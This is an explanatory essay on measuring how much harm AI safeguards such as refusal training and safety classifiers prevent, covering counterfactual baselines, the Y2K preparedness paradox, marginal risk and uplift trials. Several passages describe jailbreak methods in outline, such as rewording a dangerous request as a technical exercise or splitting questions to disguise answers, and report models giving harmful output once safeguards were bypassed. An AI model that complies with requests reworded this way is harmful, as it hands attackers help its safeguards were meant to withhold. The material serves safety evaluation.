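# Judging whether an AI safety measure prevents harm when the alternative cannot be observed

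## Why prevented harm cannot be counted directly

Companies that offer chatbots and other AI systems to the public use safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent harm from those systems, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, running a classifier (a separate program that sorts requests and blocks some of them), or banning an account. Safeguards cost money and get in the way of people with innocent questions, so companies and regulators want to know how much harm they prevent. To find out, an evaluator has to compare what happened with the counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the safeguard. The evaluator has to estimate this baseline because nobody can observe it.

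In a hypothetical case, a company puts a classifier in front of its chatbot. After a month, the log shows 1,000 blocked requests, and the company knows of no one who was harmed through the chatbot.

The same log, with 1,000 blocked requests and no known incident, could result from three different situations. The classifier may have prevented no harm, because the requests came from novelists, chemistry students, nurses checking an overdose threshold, and people who asked for something dangerous out of curiosity and would not have acted on the answer. It may have prevented 50 harms, because 50 of the people behind the requests were ready to act on the answers, for example by committing fraud with letters the chatbot wrote for them. Or it may have blocked mostly the wrong requests while 30 fraudsters got their letters from the same chatbot, and the victims never learned where the letters came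 from.

### Two outcomes for the same case

Y(1) is the outcome of a case with the safeguard, and Y(0) is the outcome of the same case without it. The case can be a single request, a user, or a month of traffic, and the outcome can be the number of harms that follow. The effect of the safeguard is Y(1) − Y(0). If a blocked user would otherwise have defrauded one person, then Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0, and the effect is −1, or one harm prevented. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines effects this way and credits the approach to *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (Rubin, 1974). Holland stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. A new classifier has one effect compared with no classifier and another compared with last year's.

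A request is either blocked or answered, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice. If the classifier blocks a request, for example, nobody sees what that person would have done with an answer. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One of Holland's examples is a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. The school can test the child at the end of the year, but it cannot find out what the same child would have scored after a year of the old course.

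Evaluators can still estimate a safeguard's average effect. The average of Y(1) − Y(0) over many people equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and the two averages can come from different people. An evaluator can therefore compare a group of users who have the safeguard with a group who do not, and subtract one average from the other. The result does not identify individual cases, so an evaluator can learn that a safeguard prevented about 10 harms per 10,000 users without learning which 10 it prevented.

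The groups must be comparable, meaning that their rates of harm would be equal if both had the safeguard or if neither did. Suppose a company applies a strict filter only to accounts with earlier warnings. Without the filter, those accounts would have caused 40 harms per 10,000 users, while ordinary accounts cause 10. The filter prevents 15 of the 40, leaving 25. Someone who compares 25 with 10 will conclude that the filter *adds* 15 harms, because the groups already differed by 30 without it. Assigning users to the groups randomly removes this kind of error on average, because the assignment doesn't depend on how dangerous a user is.

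Chance still affects the estimate when users are assigned at random. If 10,000 randomly chosen users with the safeguard cause 20 harms and 10,000 without it cause 30, the estimate is 10 harms prevented, but another draw of users would have given a different figure. Evaluators therefore report a confidence interval, a range of true values reasonably compatible with the data if chance is the only source of error. Here the usual 95% interval runs from about 4 harms added to about 24 prevented, so the observed one-third reduction is compatible with the safeguard having no effect.

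### The preparedness paradox

The unobserved outcome causes the most confusion when a precaution succeeds. People see little damage and conclude that there was little danger, when the precaution may be why the damage was small. This is called the preparedness paradox, and a standard example is the repair of the world's computers before the year 2000 ("Y2K").

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save expensive memory, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that the United States spent about $100 billion on the problem. Hundreds of faults emerged after 1 January 2000, but none caused serious disruption. The historian Zachary Loeb, interviewed in KSJD's *Y2K* (2024), said that when people do what a crisis requires, others often remember the crisis as a joke.

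People still dispute whether the Y2K crisis required the money spent on repairs. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary. The *Practical Programmer* columnist in Communications of the ACM suspected that 99% of the money was well spent, and complained that critics would condemn programmers whether or not they did the work. John Koskinen, who led the US government's effort, flew to New York in the last hours of 1999 to reassure the public. He told Time two decades later that he would not have boarded the plane if nobody had done anything about the problem.

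These are informed opinions about Y(0). Turning the clock forward on an unrepaired system gives better evidence, because it is about as close as anyone can come to observing Y(0) directly. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) collects tests of this kind. Thomas had led Deloitte's international Y2K business and so had a stake in the answer, but other firms ran the tests. In mid-1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility tried something similar in 1998, and its computers shut the reactor down.

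The economist Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, accepted that the repairs had prevented some minor problems but argued that most of the money was wasted. Much of the argument rests on countries and firms that did little and had no significant trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, countries in eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, and many small firms fixed faults as they appeared, a policy known as "fix on failure". Quiggin also noted that the consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999, but no critical system was reported to have failed that year, which was a reason to expect few failures in 2000.

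Quiggin was, in effect, using outcomes in the unprepared countries as the Y(0) of the prepared ones. Thomas's account gives two reasons to doubt this comparison. First, Italy had done some preparation. Thomas quotes figures showing that it spent about $97 per telephone line for 1999, against $195 in the United States. Second, late starters benefited from the work of others, since suppliers had by then corrected their products and automated tools had cut the cost of repair from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. A country that did little while others did a great deal is therefore poor evidence of what would have happened if nobody had done anything. But Quiggin argued that borrowed tools could hardly have saved Italy if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices that each needed checking, and that if borrowing did work, Australia should have tried it.

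People disagree partly because they compare the repair programme with different alternatives. The clock tests are convincing evidence that some unrepaired systems would have failed, but much weaker evidence about how long the failures would have lasted. Quiggin proposed fixing most faults when they surfaced, rather than leaving them in place. The programme looks necessary when compared with no repair at all, but much of it looks excessive when compared with fix on failure. The committee's own report gives the sceptics some support. Testing in late 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001% for embedded chips (the small processors inside other equipment), against earlier projections of 2–3%, so that part of the danger had been small regardless of any repairs.

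Hardly anyone tried to settle the remaining questions about Y2K. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and Quiggin found that the official accounting for it was a 17-page report that made no attempt to weigh costs against benefits. Incentives partly explain this, because a manager who spent too much could credit the repairs for the lack of breakdowns, while one who spent too little would be blamed for any that occurred. In *Y2K*, Quiggin looked back after 25 years and reported that few people had changed their minds. After a quiet month, the team behind an AI classifier and a colleague who thinks the classifier is pointless are in much the same position.

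### Three shortcuts

People who have only a log and an incident file commonly try to estimate prevented harm without a comparison group in three ways. Each relies on assumptions they cannot confirm from the log.

Counting blocked requests measures prevented harm only if every blocked request would have led to harm had the chatbot answered it. Each block must also have ended the attempt, so that the person did not try again with different wording or get the same help elsewhere.

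Comparing the rate of harm before and after a safeguard is introduced measures the safeguard's effect only if two assumptions hold. The first, which Holland called temporal stability, is that the rate would have stayed the same without the safeguard. This fails when live traffic drifts towards other users or other uses. The second, which Holland called causal transience, is that the earlier period had no lasting effect on the people in the later one. This fails if users learned in the first month how to get what they wanted in the second.

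An absence of incidents is evidence that a safeguard prevented harm only if harm was likely without it and the evaluator would have noticed any harm that occurred. If there was no danger, there would have been no incidents even without the safeguard.

Counts of reported incidents can miss harm that did occur, as they did with the year 2000 computer bug. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem observed that 32 countries, including Britain, Canada and Germany, reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, attributed this partly to embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Other harm went unreported because nobody knew of it. A date fault in a hospital computer in Sheffield produced 150 wrong results in prenatal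 screening for Down's syndrome, so women at high risk were told that their risk was low. The error went undetected for four months, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, and even an honest count of the hospital's known incidents would have missed it during that time.

### Grading the blocked requests

A count of blocked requests becomes more informative once a grader reviews them. The grader is the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. A classifier's output is a decision to block or allow a request, and it fails when it blocks a harmless request or allows a harmful one, meaning one that seeks help with something dangerous. The grader's verdicts are used to calculate precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are really harmful, and recall, which is the share of all harmful cases that the safeguard flags.

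The table puts invented numbers to the three possible histories of the 1,000 blocked requests.

| | Nothing prevented | 50 harms prevented | Unreported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests among them | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Harmful requests let through | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Precision | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Known incidents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
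| Harms without the safeguard, Y(0) | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Harms with the safeguard, Y(1) | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Harms prevented, Y(0) − Y(1) | 0 | 50 | 10 |

In the left-hand column, 400 of the 1,000 blocked requests are harmful, so the classifier's precision is 40%. It caught those 400 and missed another 100, so its recall is 400 out of 500, or 80%. Precision is fairly easy to estimate. If a grader reads 200 randomly chosen blocked requests and judges 80 of them harmful, the estimate is 40%, with a confidence interval from about a third to a little under half. Recall takes far more work to estimate, because the 100 missed requests are scattered among everything the classifier let through, which might be a million conversations.

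Even perfect grading would not recover the figures in the bottom row, because the grader judges what a person asked for, while the harm depends on what that person would have done with the answer. The safeguards in the left-hand and middle columns have the same precision and recall, but one prevented 50 harms and the other prevented none. The classifier on the right caught only a fifth of the harmful requests, yet it prevented 10 more harms than the one on the left, which caught four fifths.

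## Choosing the outcome and the baseline

Before collecting data, an evaluator has to decide which outcome to count, in which population, and compared with what. A company that wants to prevent fraud could count victims, letters that its chatbot wrote for fraudsters, or requests that its classifier blocked. The company rarely hears of victims, and blocked requests are a poor measure of harm. Researchers who test safeguards therefore often compromise by counting the model answers that a grader considers harmful.

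The choice of population can change the result just as much. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added classifiers to a Claude model from the AI company Anthropic to block help with chemical weapons. On a sample of ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which mostly reflects the inconvenience to ordinary users. Refusals rose from 14% to more than 95% on a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and this increase reflects resistance to attackers.

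### Three baselines

Suppose that 100 people try to commit fraud in a month, and 43 succeed when a company's chatbot has a new filter. The table compares this result with three baselines.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Frauds in the baseline | Frauds with the new filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot with no filter | How much does the new filter prevent in total? | 50 | 43 |
| The chatbot with last year's filter | How much does the upgrade prevent? | 46 | 43 |
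| Other tools only, with no access to the chatbot | How much does the chatbot still add? | 40 | 43 |

The gap between 50 and 40 is the unfiltered chatbot's uplift, meaning how much more people can do with it than with the other means available. If the chatbot refused every request, 40 people would still succeed with other tools, so a filter can prevent at most 10 frauds, and the new one prevents seven.

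Even "no safeguard" needs a definition, because developers often build some safety into the model itself. Sharma and colleagues ran the same attacks against four versions of a system, and counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. About 16% of attacks succeeded against a model trained only to be helpful, and about 14% against a model also trained to refuse harmful requests. Adding a classifier that reads the user's input cut the rate to 2%, and adding another that reads the model's output cut it to 0.5%. The two classifiers together lowered the rate by about 13.5 percentage points from the baseline of the model with refusal training. The drop is about 15.5 points if the baseline is the helpful-only model, but that includes the effect of the refusal training.

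The baseline also depends on the attacks. A rate of 16% is low for a model with no safeguards, and the researchers suspected that attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. The researchers also built a separate set of attacks and kept only those that worked against a helpful-only model. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with refusal training but no classifiers.

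A company can't measure the third baseline from its own logs, because it concerns what people do elsewhere. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out one way to estimate it for cyberattacks, using scenarios that range from phishing to espionage. The modellers estimate the risk in each scenario twice, first assuming that attackers make no significant use of AI and then assuming that every attacker uses it fully. The difference is the marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds.

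### When two success rates are comparable

Many evaluators test safeguards by red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. They summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader judges to have produced the forbidden behaviour. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that conclusions drawn from comparing these rates often lack support. An example is concluding that a classifier halved the danger because the rate fell from 40% to 20% after a company added it. A success rate is an estimate of an underlying quantity, such as the probability that a certain kind of attacker gets a certain kind of answer. For a meaningful comparison, the two underlying quantities must be comparable, and each rate must validly measure its own quantity.

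They explain comparability with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the 65% is a two-year survival rate and the 40% is a three-year rate, the figures don't show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. Some patients who were alive after two years may have died in the third. The same mistake occurs in red teaming. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%, but the first figure was based on 392 answers per request and the second on only one.

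To make the underlying quantity explicit, they recommend writing down a threat model with three parts:

- **Success criteria** define which answers count as failures. A definition can be exact and still be useless, as it would be if a failure were any answer containing the word "hibiscus".
- **The distribution of goals** describes what attackers ask for and how often. Suppose a filter lets through 10% of requests for fake bank letters and 50% of requests for false invoices. If 60% of the requests are for bank letters, the overall success rate is 26%. If 80% are, it is 18%, although the filter is the same.
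- **Conditions** cover what the attackers have to work with, such as time, number of attempts, and knowledge of the system.

Two tests can share a threat model and still give misleading results if the measurements are poor. For example, the test requests may not match the intended goals. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one request in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the 10 requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly acceptable in two.

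Grader error can also make equally safe systems look different. If a system really fails with probability α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly counts as failures. In one of the paper's examples, two systems both fail half the time and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader catches 76% of real failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable answers on one system, against 90% and 30% on the other.

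A safeguard can lead graders to misjudge a model's answers by changing their style. Claude 2.1, for example, had a distinctive way of responding safely that graders frequently mistook for harmful behaviour. An evaluator therefore needs to check the grader's accuracy separately on answers given with and without the safeguard.

### One refusal rate and several verdicts

Anthropic's published refusal rates show how much the verdict can depend on the baseline. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a new classifier system that guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a silent run on a month of live traffic, its flag rate (the share of all traffic marked for blocking) was 0.050%, or 500 queries per million.

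| Earlier system | Refusal rate | How the new system's 0.050% compares |
|---|---|---|
| System reported by Sharma and colleagues | 0.38% | 87% lower |
| "Last generation" system tested by Cunningham and colleagues | 0.073% | 32% lower |
| Exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request | 0.038% | 32% higher |
| Two-stage cascade, which sends only suspicious exchanges to a costlier classifier | 0.036% | 39% higher |

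In their text, Cunningham and colleagues call the new system's rate substantially lower than the 0.38%, and their table includes the other three figures. A company that already runs the last-generation system would see modestly fewer refusals. A company choosing among the newer designs would find that the two-stage cascade refuses fewer queries, but costs about eight times as much to run and did worse in red teaming. Any of these systems looks excellent compared with an early prototype that Sharma and colleagues also tested, which refused about 44% of traffic.

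The 0.38% and the 0.050% also measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.050% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged, including any that the model would have refused anyway. If there were any, the system added refusals on less than 0.050% of queries. The classifiers behind the 0.38% also covered only chemical weapons. The same method, applied to the broader set of weapons, wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

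Those differences suggest that the improvement is larger than it looks, but the change of unit from queries to conversations could mean it is smaller. If the average conversation had five queries, and each refused conversation contained one refused query, then 0.38% of conversations would be 0.076% of queries, almost the same as the last generation's 0.073%.

A classifier that never blocked anything would have the best possible refusal rate, so an evaluator also needs an outcome that measures protection.

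### A baseline that moves

Attackers' tools change over time, and a safeguard's effect can change with them. After restoring access to its Claude Fable 5 model in mid-2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The rating depends partly on capability gain, which is how much more attackers can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest rating, regardless of how easy it is to find or use.

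Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If someone did the same today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, but the baseline has changed. By the same reasoning, a filter that stopped a model from revealing Log4Shell could have prevented harm in 2021 but would prevent none now, so an estimate of a safeguard's effect needs to state the date it applies to.

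This baseline also influences what Anthropic tries to block. It wants Fable 5's classifiers to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. It treats vulnerabilities that other models can find as lower risk, since defenders benefit from finding and fixing them. The classifiers still block many requests to find these vulnerabilities as a precaution.

The same comparison came up in a dispute over Anthropic's model Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to disable the model for all customers. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded that day that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*,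 later tests confirmed this for several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The bypass was a failure compared with a Fable 5 whose safeguards had held, but it gave attackers little help in finding the flaws in the Amazon report beyond what other available models offered. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the second comparison, and finding the same flaws with other models doesn't show what else the bypass could have unlocked.

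### The dispute over marginal risk

There is a good case for judging an AI system by what it adds to other available tools. If everyone whom a filter blocks can easily get the same help elsewhere, the filter inconveniences legitimate users without protecting anyone. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied this test to open models, which anyone can download and run. They argued that earlier studies were too incomplete to show that these models increased risk. Their own analysis found little added risk in cybersecurity but considerable added risk from fake intimate images, so the test can count against a developer as well as in its favour.

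Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) agree in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure. They add that it is easier to estimate than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about their probability. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. It also notes that a comparison made at release cannot determine how much harm a model will cause later, for example after users modify it.

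The main objection is that every developer can excuse itself by pointing to the others. Suppose two chatbots would each help the same 10 fraudsters. A filter on only one chatbot would prevent no fraud, because the fraudsters would switch to the other, but filters on both would prevent 10 frauds. Each company can truthfully say that its chatbot adds no risk, given that the other exists. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who falls ill after working in several asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause the disease. Protecting the worker at one mine would not have prevented the illness, yet some courts would hold every company liable. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems.

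Small increases can also accumulate. If each of 10 successive models raises the risk by 5% compared with the models already available, every release looks minor, but the total risk rises by 63%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes other modern AI systems. A comparison with a baseline fixed at 2023 technology would show the full 63% increase.

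By October 2025, at least six companies had safety policies that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Williams and colleagues explain that to justify weakening a safeguard this way, a company would have to show that a competitor's model is as dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully raise total risk. The company may not know enough about the competitor to show any of this. Total risk could rise if attackers are unaware of the competitor's model, find it hard to switch, or can do more with both models than with either alone. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, and those people were not looking for a less safe alternative.

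Some developers limit their use of this argument. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than the competitor. That would stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it could still lower its safeguards nearly to the level of a careless competitor's.

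Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends taking competitors into account by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It requires the company to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution, the marginal risk, is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

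Part of the dispute comes from using one baseline for two purposes. An evaluator estimating how many frauds a filter prevents this month has to consider what else fraudsters can use this month. But judging whether the total risk from AI is acceptable requires a baseline that does not rise with every release. Anthropic uses both kinds of baseline. Its draft jailbreak scale refers to current tools, while its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Evaluators can report both results, as long as they give the baseline and date for each.

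### A specification to complete before collecting data

An evaluator who chooses the baseline after seeing the results could present the same 0.050% as a large improvement or a step backwards. Writing down the choices beforehand makes this harder. The example below is for a hypothetical test of a fraud filter.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to replace last year's filter with the new one |
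| Outcome | Usable fraud letters, as a substitute for frauds, which the company cannot count |
| Success criteria | The letter impersonates a real organisation and asks for money or a password |
| Population | People seeking fraud letters, represented by 1,000 test requests |
| Distribution of goals | 60% bank letters and 40% false invoices, in line with last quarter's confirmed cases |
| Conditions | A new account, up to 10 attempts per request, and no inside knowledge of the filter |
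| Main baseline | Last year's filter, with the same model, requests and conditions |
| Other baselines | No filter; other tools available on the test date; tools available at the end of 2023 |
| Measure | Share of requests that produce a usable letter within 10 attempts |
| Grader | Two reviewers who don't know which filter was running, with a separate check of their error rates for each filter |
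| Cost to ordinary users | Share of queries refused in a random sample of normal traffic |
| Decision rule | Adopt the new filter if successful requests fall by at least a fifth and ordinary refusals rise by no more than 0.01 percentage points |

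## Testing with and without the safeguard before release

Before release, an evaluator can give the same tasks to a matched pair, two versions of a chatbot that differ only in the safeguard. The version without the safeguard supplies the baseline. For the chatbot's answers, this comes close to observing both Y(1) and Y(0), the outcomes with and without the safeguard, but it doesn't show what people would do with those answers.

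A chatbot's answers are partly random, so evaluators collect several answers to each request. If a grader judges three of four answers harmful without the safeguard and one of four with it, the estimated effect on that request is a drop of 50 percentage points in the rate of harmful answers. The average of these estimates over all requests is the estimated effect on the test set.

Testing with and without the safeguard is easier for a classifier than for safety training. An evaluator can switch off a classifier and leave the model unchanged. Safety training alters the model itself, so the developer has to train two models, one with it and one without, and keep everything else about them the same.

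### A controlled pair and a production pair

In August 2025, OpenAI researchers compared two kinds of safety training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and either comply fully or decline. A user can get around it by hiding a dangerous request behind innocent wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 refused a request about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but gave full calculations when the same question was worded as a technical exercise.

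Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. During training, each answer's reward is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1. Detailed instructions for a crime might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles and suggests a legal alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6.

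The researchers tested this method on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in the kind of safety training they received. They had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same training data. The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. Those two also differed in architecture, training data and general ability.

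Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic, and an AI grader checked the answers against OpenAI's content policy. The grader also labelled each prompt benign, malicious or "dual-use", meaning the user's intent was unclear. Separately, human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing the policy or knowing which model wrote each answer.

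| Measure | Controlled pair: safe-completion compared with refusal training | Production pair: GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts (AI grader) | Higher | 9 points higher |
| Safety on malicious prompts (AI grader) | Similar | 10 points higher |
| Safety on 620 prompts related to biological risk (AI grader) | Similar | Substantially higher |
| Answers rated safe (human reviewers) | 90% against 87% | 90% against 85% |
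| Answers rated clearly unsafe (human reviewers) | A third fewer | Half as many |
| Judged the more helpful of the two (human reviewers) | 53% against 30% | 56% against 32% |

The controlled pair gives the better evidence about the training method, and it mainly shows a gain in helpfulness with similar or slightly better safety. Its baseline is refusal training, so it can't show how much harmful output either method prevents compared with no safety training.

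Comparing the production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, shows how much safer the newer product's answers were, which is useful for deciding whether to switch. It doesn't show why they were safer. Yuan and colleagues took the larger gains as a sign that safe-completion training suits stronger models. But GPT-5 Thinking might have given safer answers than o3 even if it had been trained the old way, because it was a better model. Distinguishing these explanations would require a version of GPT-5 Thinking with refusal training.

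The study's severity figures are also easy to misread. Among unsafe answers to the prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's carried moderate or high potential for harm. A share of unsafe answers can fall with no reduction in serious harm. If a model gives 10 unsafe answers, four of them serious, the share is 40%. If it gave the same four serious answers and 16 minor ones, the share would be 20%. The paper's appendix avoids this problem by also reporting severity across all answers.

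### Differences between training runs

Even a carefully controlled pair of models can differ by chance, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which a number called the seed determines. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small models several times with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, the model from one run fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%.

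Other researchers have found similar variation. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), models trained with the same recipe but different seeds differed by up to 2.3 percentage points in how often they gave harmful answers, and by up to 8 points in how often they refused needlessly. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues measured how often jailbreaks worked on 150 small models. They attributed 19% of the variation to the seed of the later training stage and 32% to differences between runs of the initial training.

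These models were much smaller than OpenAI's, and larger ones may vary less. Still, the three-point safety gap that human reviewers found in OpenAI's controlled pair is small enough that the choice of seed could plausibly explain it. The study's error bars don't rule this out, because they measure the spread of scores for the models OpenAI trained, not the variation between models trained with different seeds. The seed is less likely to explain the 23-point helpfulness gap. A developer could test both gaps by training several pairs with different seeds and checking whether the gaps persist.

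### Scoring against an unguarded model

An attacker who gets past a safeguard doesn't necessarily get a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two jailbreaks that broke a question into pieces and disguised the answer. The model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% without a jailbreak to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Counting every answer that gets past the safeguard as a complete failure would therefore exaggerate the danger.

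This is why Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. They measured detail by having a language model write a list of criteria for each forbidden question, then using language models to count how many criteria an answer met. For example, if the unguarded model's answer meets 16 criteria, another answer counts as harmful if it meets at least eight.

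This makes the score measure how much the safeguard takes away, rather than how much danger remains. If a more capable unguarded model met 20 criteria, the threshold would rise to 10, and an answer that met nine would count as a success for the safeguard instead of a failure, even though it would give the attacker the same help. If the unguarded model knew little and met only four criteria, an answer that met two would count as harmful, though it might be useless. Evaluators who compare models of different ability therefore need a fixed threshold as well.

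Cunningham and colleagues used the relative score to define a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that gets harmful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older classifier system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate. However, the older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. The researchers expected this to matter little because earlier tests had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. Still, the difference in rates could be due to the different models, or to chance, since red-teamers found only two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier.

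### Publishing results from before and after

A model can pass a safety test because its safeguards work, or because it lacks the knowledge to be dangerous. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore argues that companies should report results from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results show what attackers could gain by bypassing the safeguards, removing them through further training, or stealing the unguarded model, while the later results show whether the safeguards work.

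The researchers illustrated this with questions that test knowledge relevant to chemical weapons but look harmless enough to get past safety filters. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% right. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15%, so a knowledge test alone would have missed a large difference in safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also complied with fewer than 15% but got only 55% of the knowledge questions right. A compliance test alone would have shown little difference between it and o1, although o1 could reveal more of this knowledge if its safeguards failed. The researchers had no access to models without safeguards, so they used the knowledge scores as a substitute for a true pre-mitigation test.

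At the time, OpenAI had published results for o1 with and without safeguards. Anthropic had published capability results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but Bowen and colleagues found no matching results for the guarded versions. Google had reported results only for the guarded version of Gemini 1.5.

Developers have proprietary and security reasons for withholding results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how much AI helps people perform tasks. Three of the 16 studies discussed were unlikely to be made public for such reasons. Even published results often lack basic details. One interviewee complained that companies' reports did not make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something at length.

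The security concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of where an unguarded model is most useful could guide attackers as well as regulators. It is a weaker reason for leaving out how much time participants had. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies should at least disclose whether the unguarded model crosses a preset danger threshold, and give government institutes secure access to that model. The disclosure would reveal little to attackers, but outsiders could not use it to calculate a safeguard's effect. The institutes could calculate that effect by running their own tests.

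### Randomised uplift trials

Matched pairs show what a model writes, but not what a person can do with it. To measure that, researchers run a randomised uplift trial. They randomly assign people to use either internet search alone or search and an AI model, then compare how many in each group complete the task.

In the earlier fraud example, a trial comparing people with and without the unfiltered chatbot would estimate its uplift, which was 10 frauds. Measuring the seven frauds that the new filter prevented would require a third group with access to the filtered chatbot.

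Most of the large public trials concern biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

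In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) described an earlier, smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where 10 employees tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used written questions and computer tasks instead. They randomly assigned 47 participants with technical backgrounds to work with or without AI, while 10 others alternated between the two.

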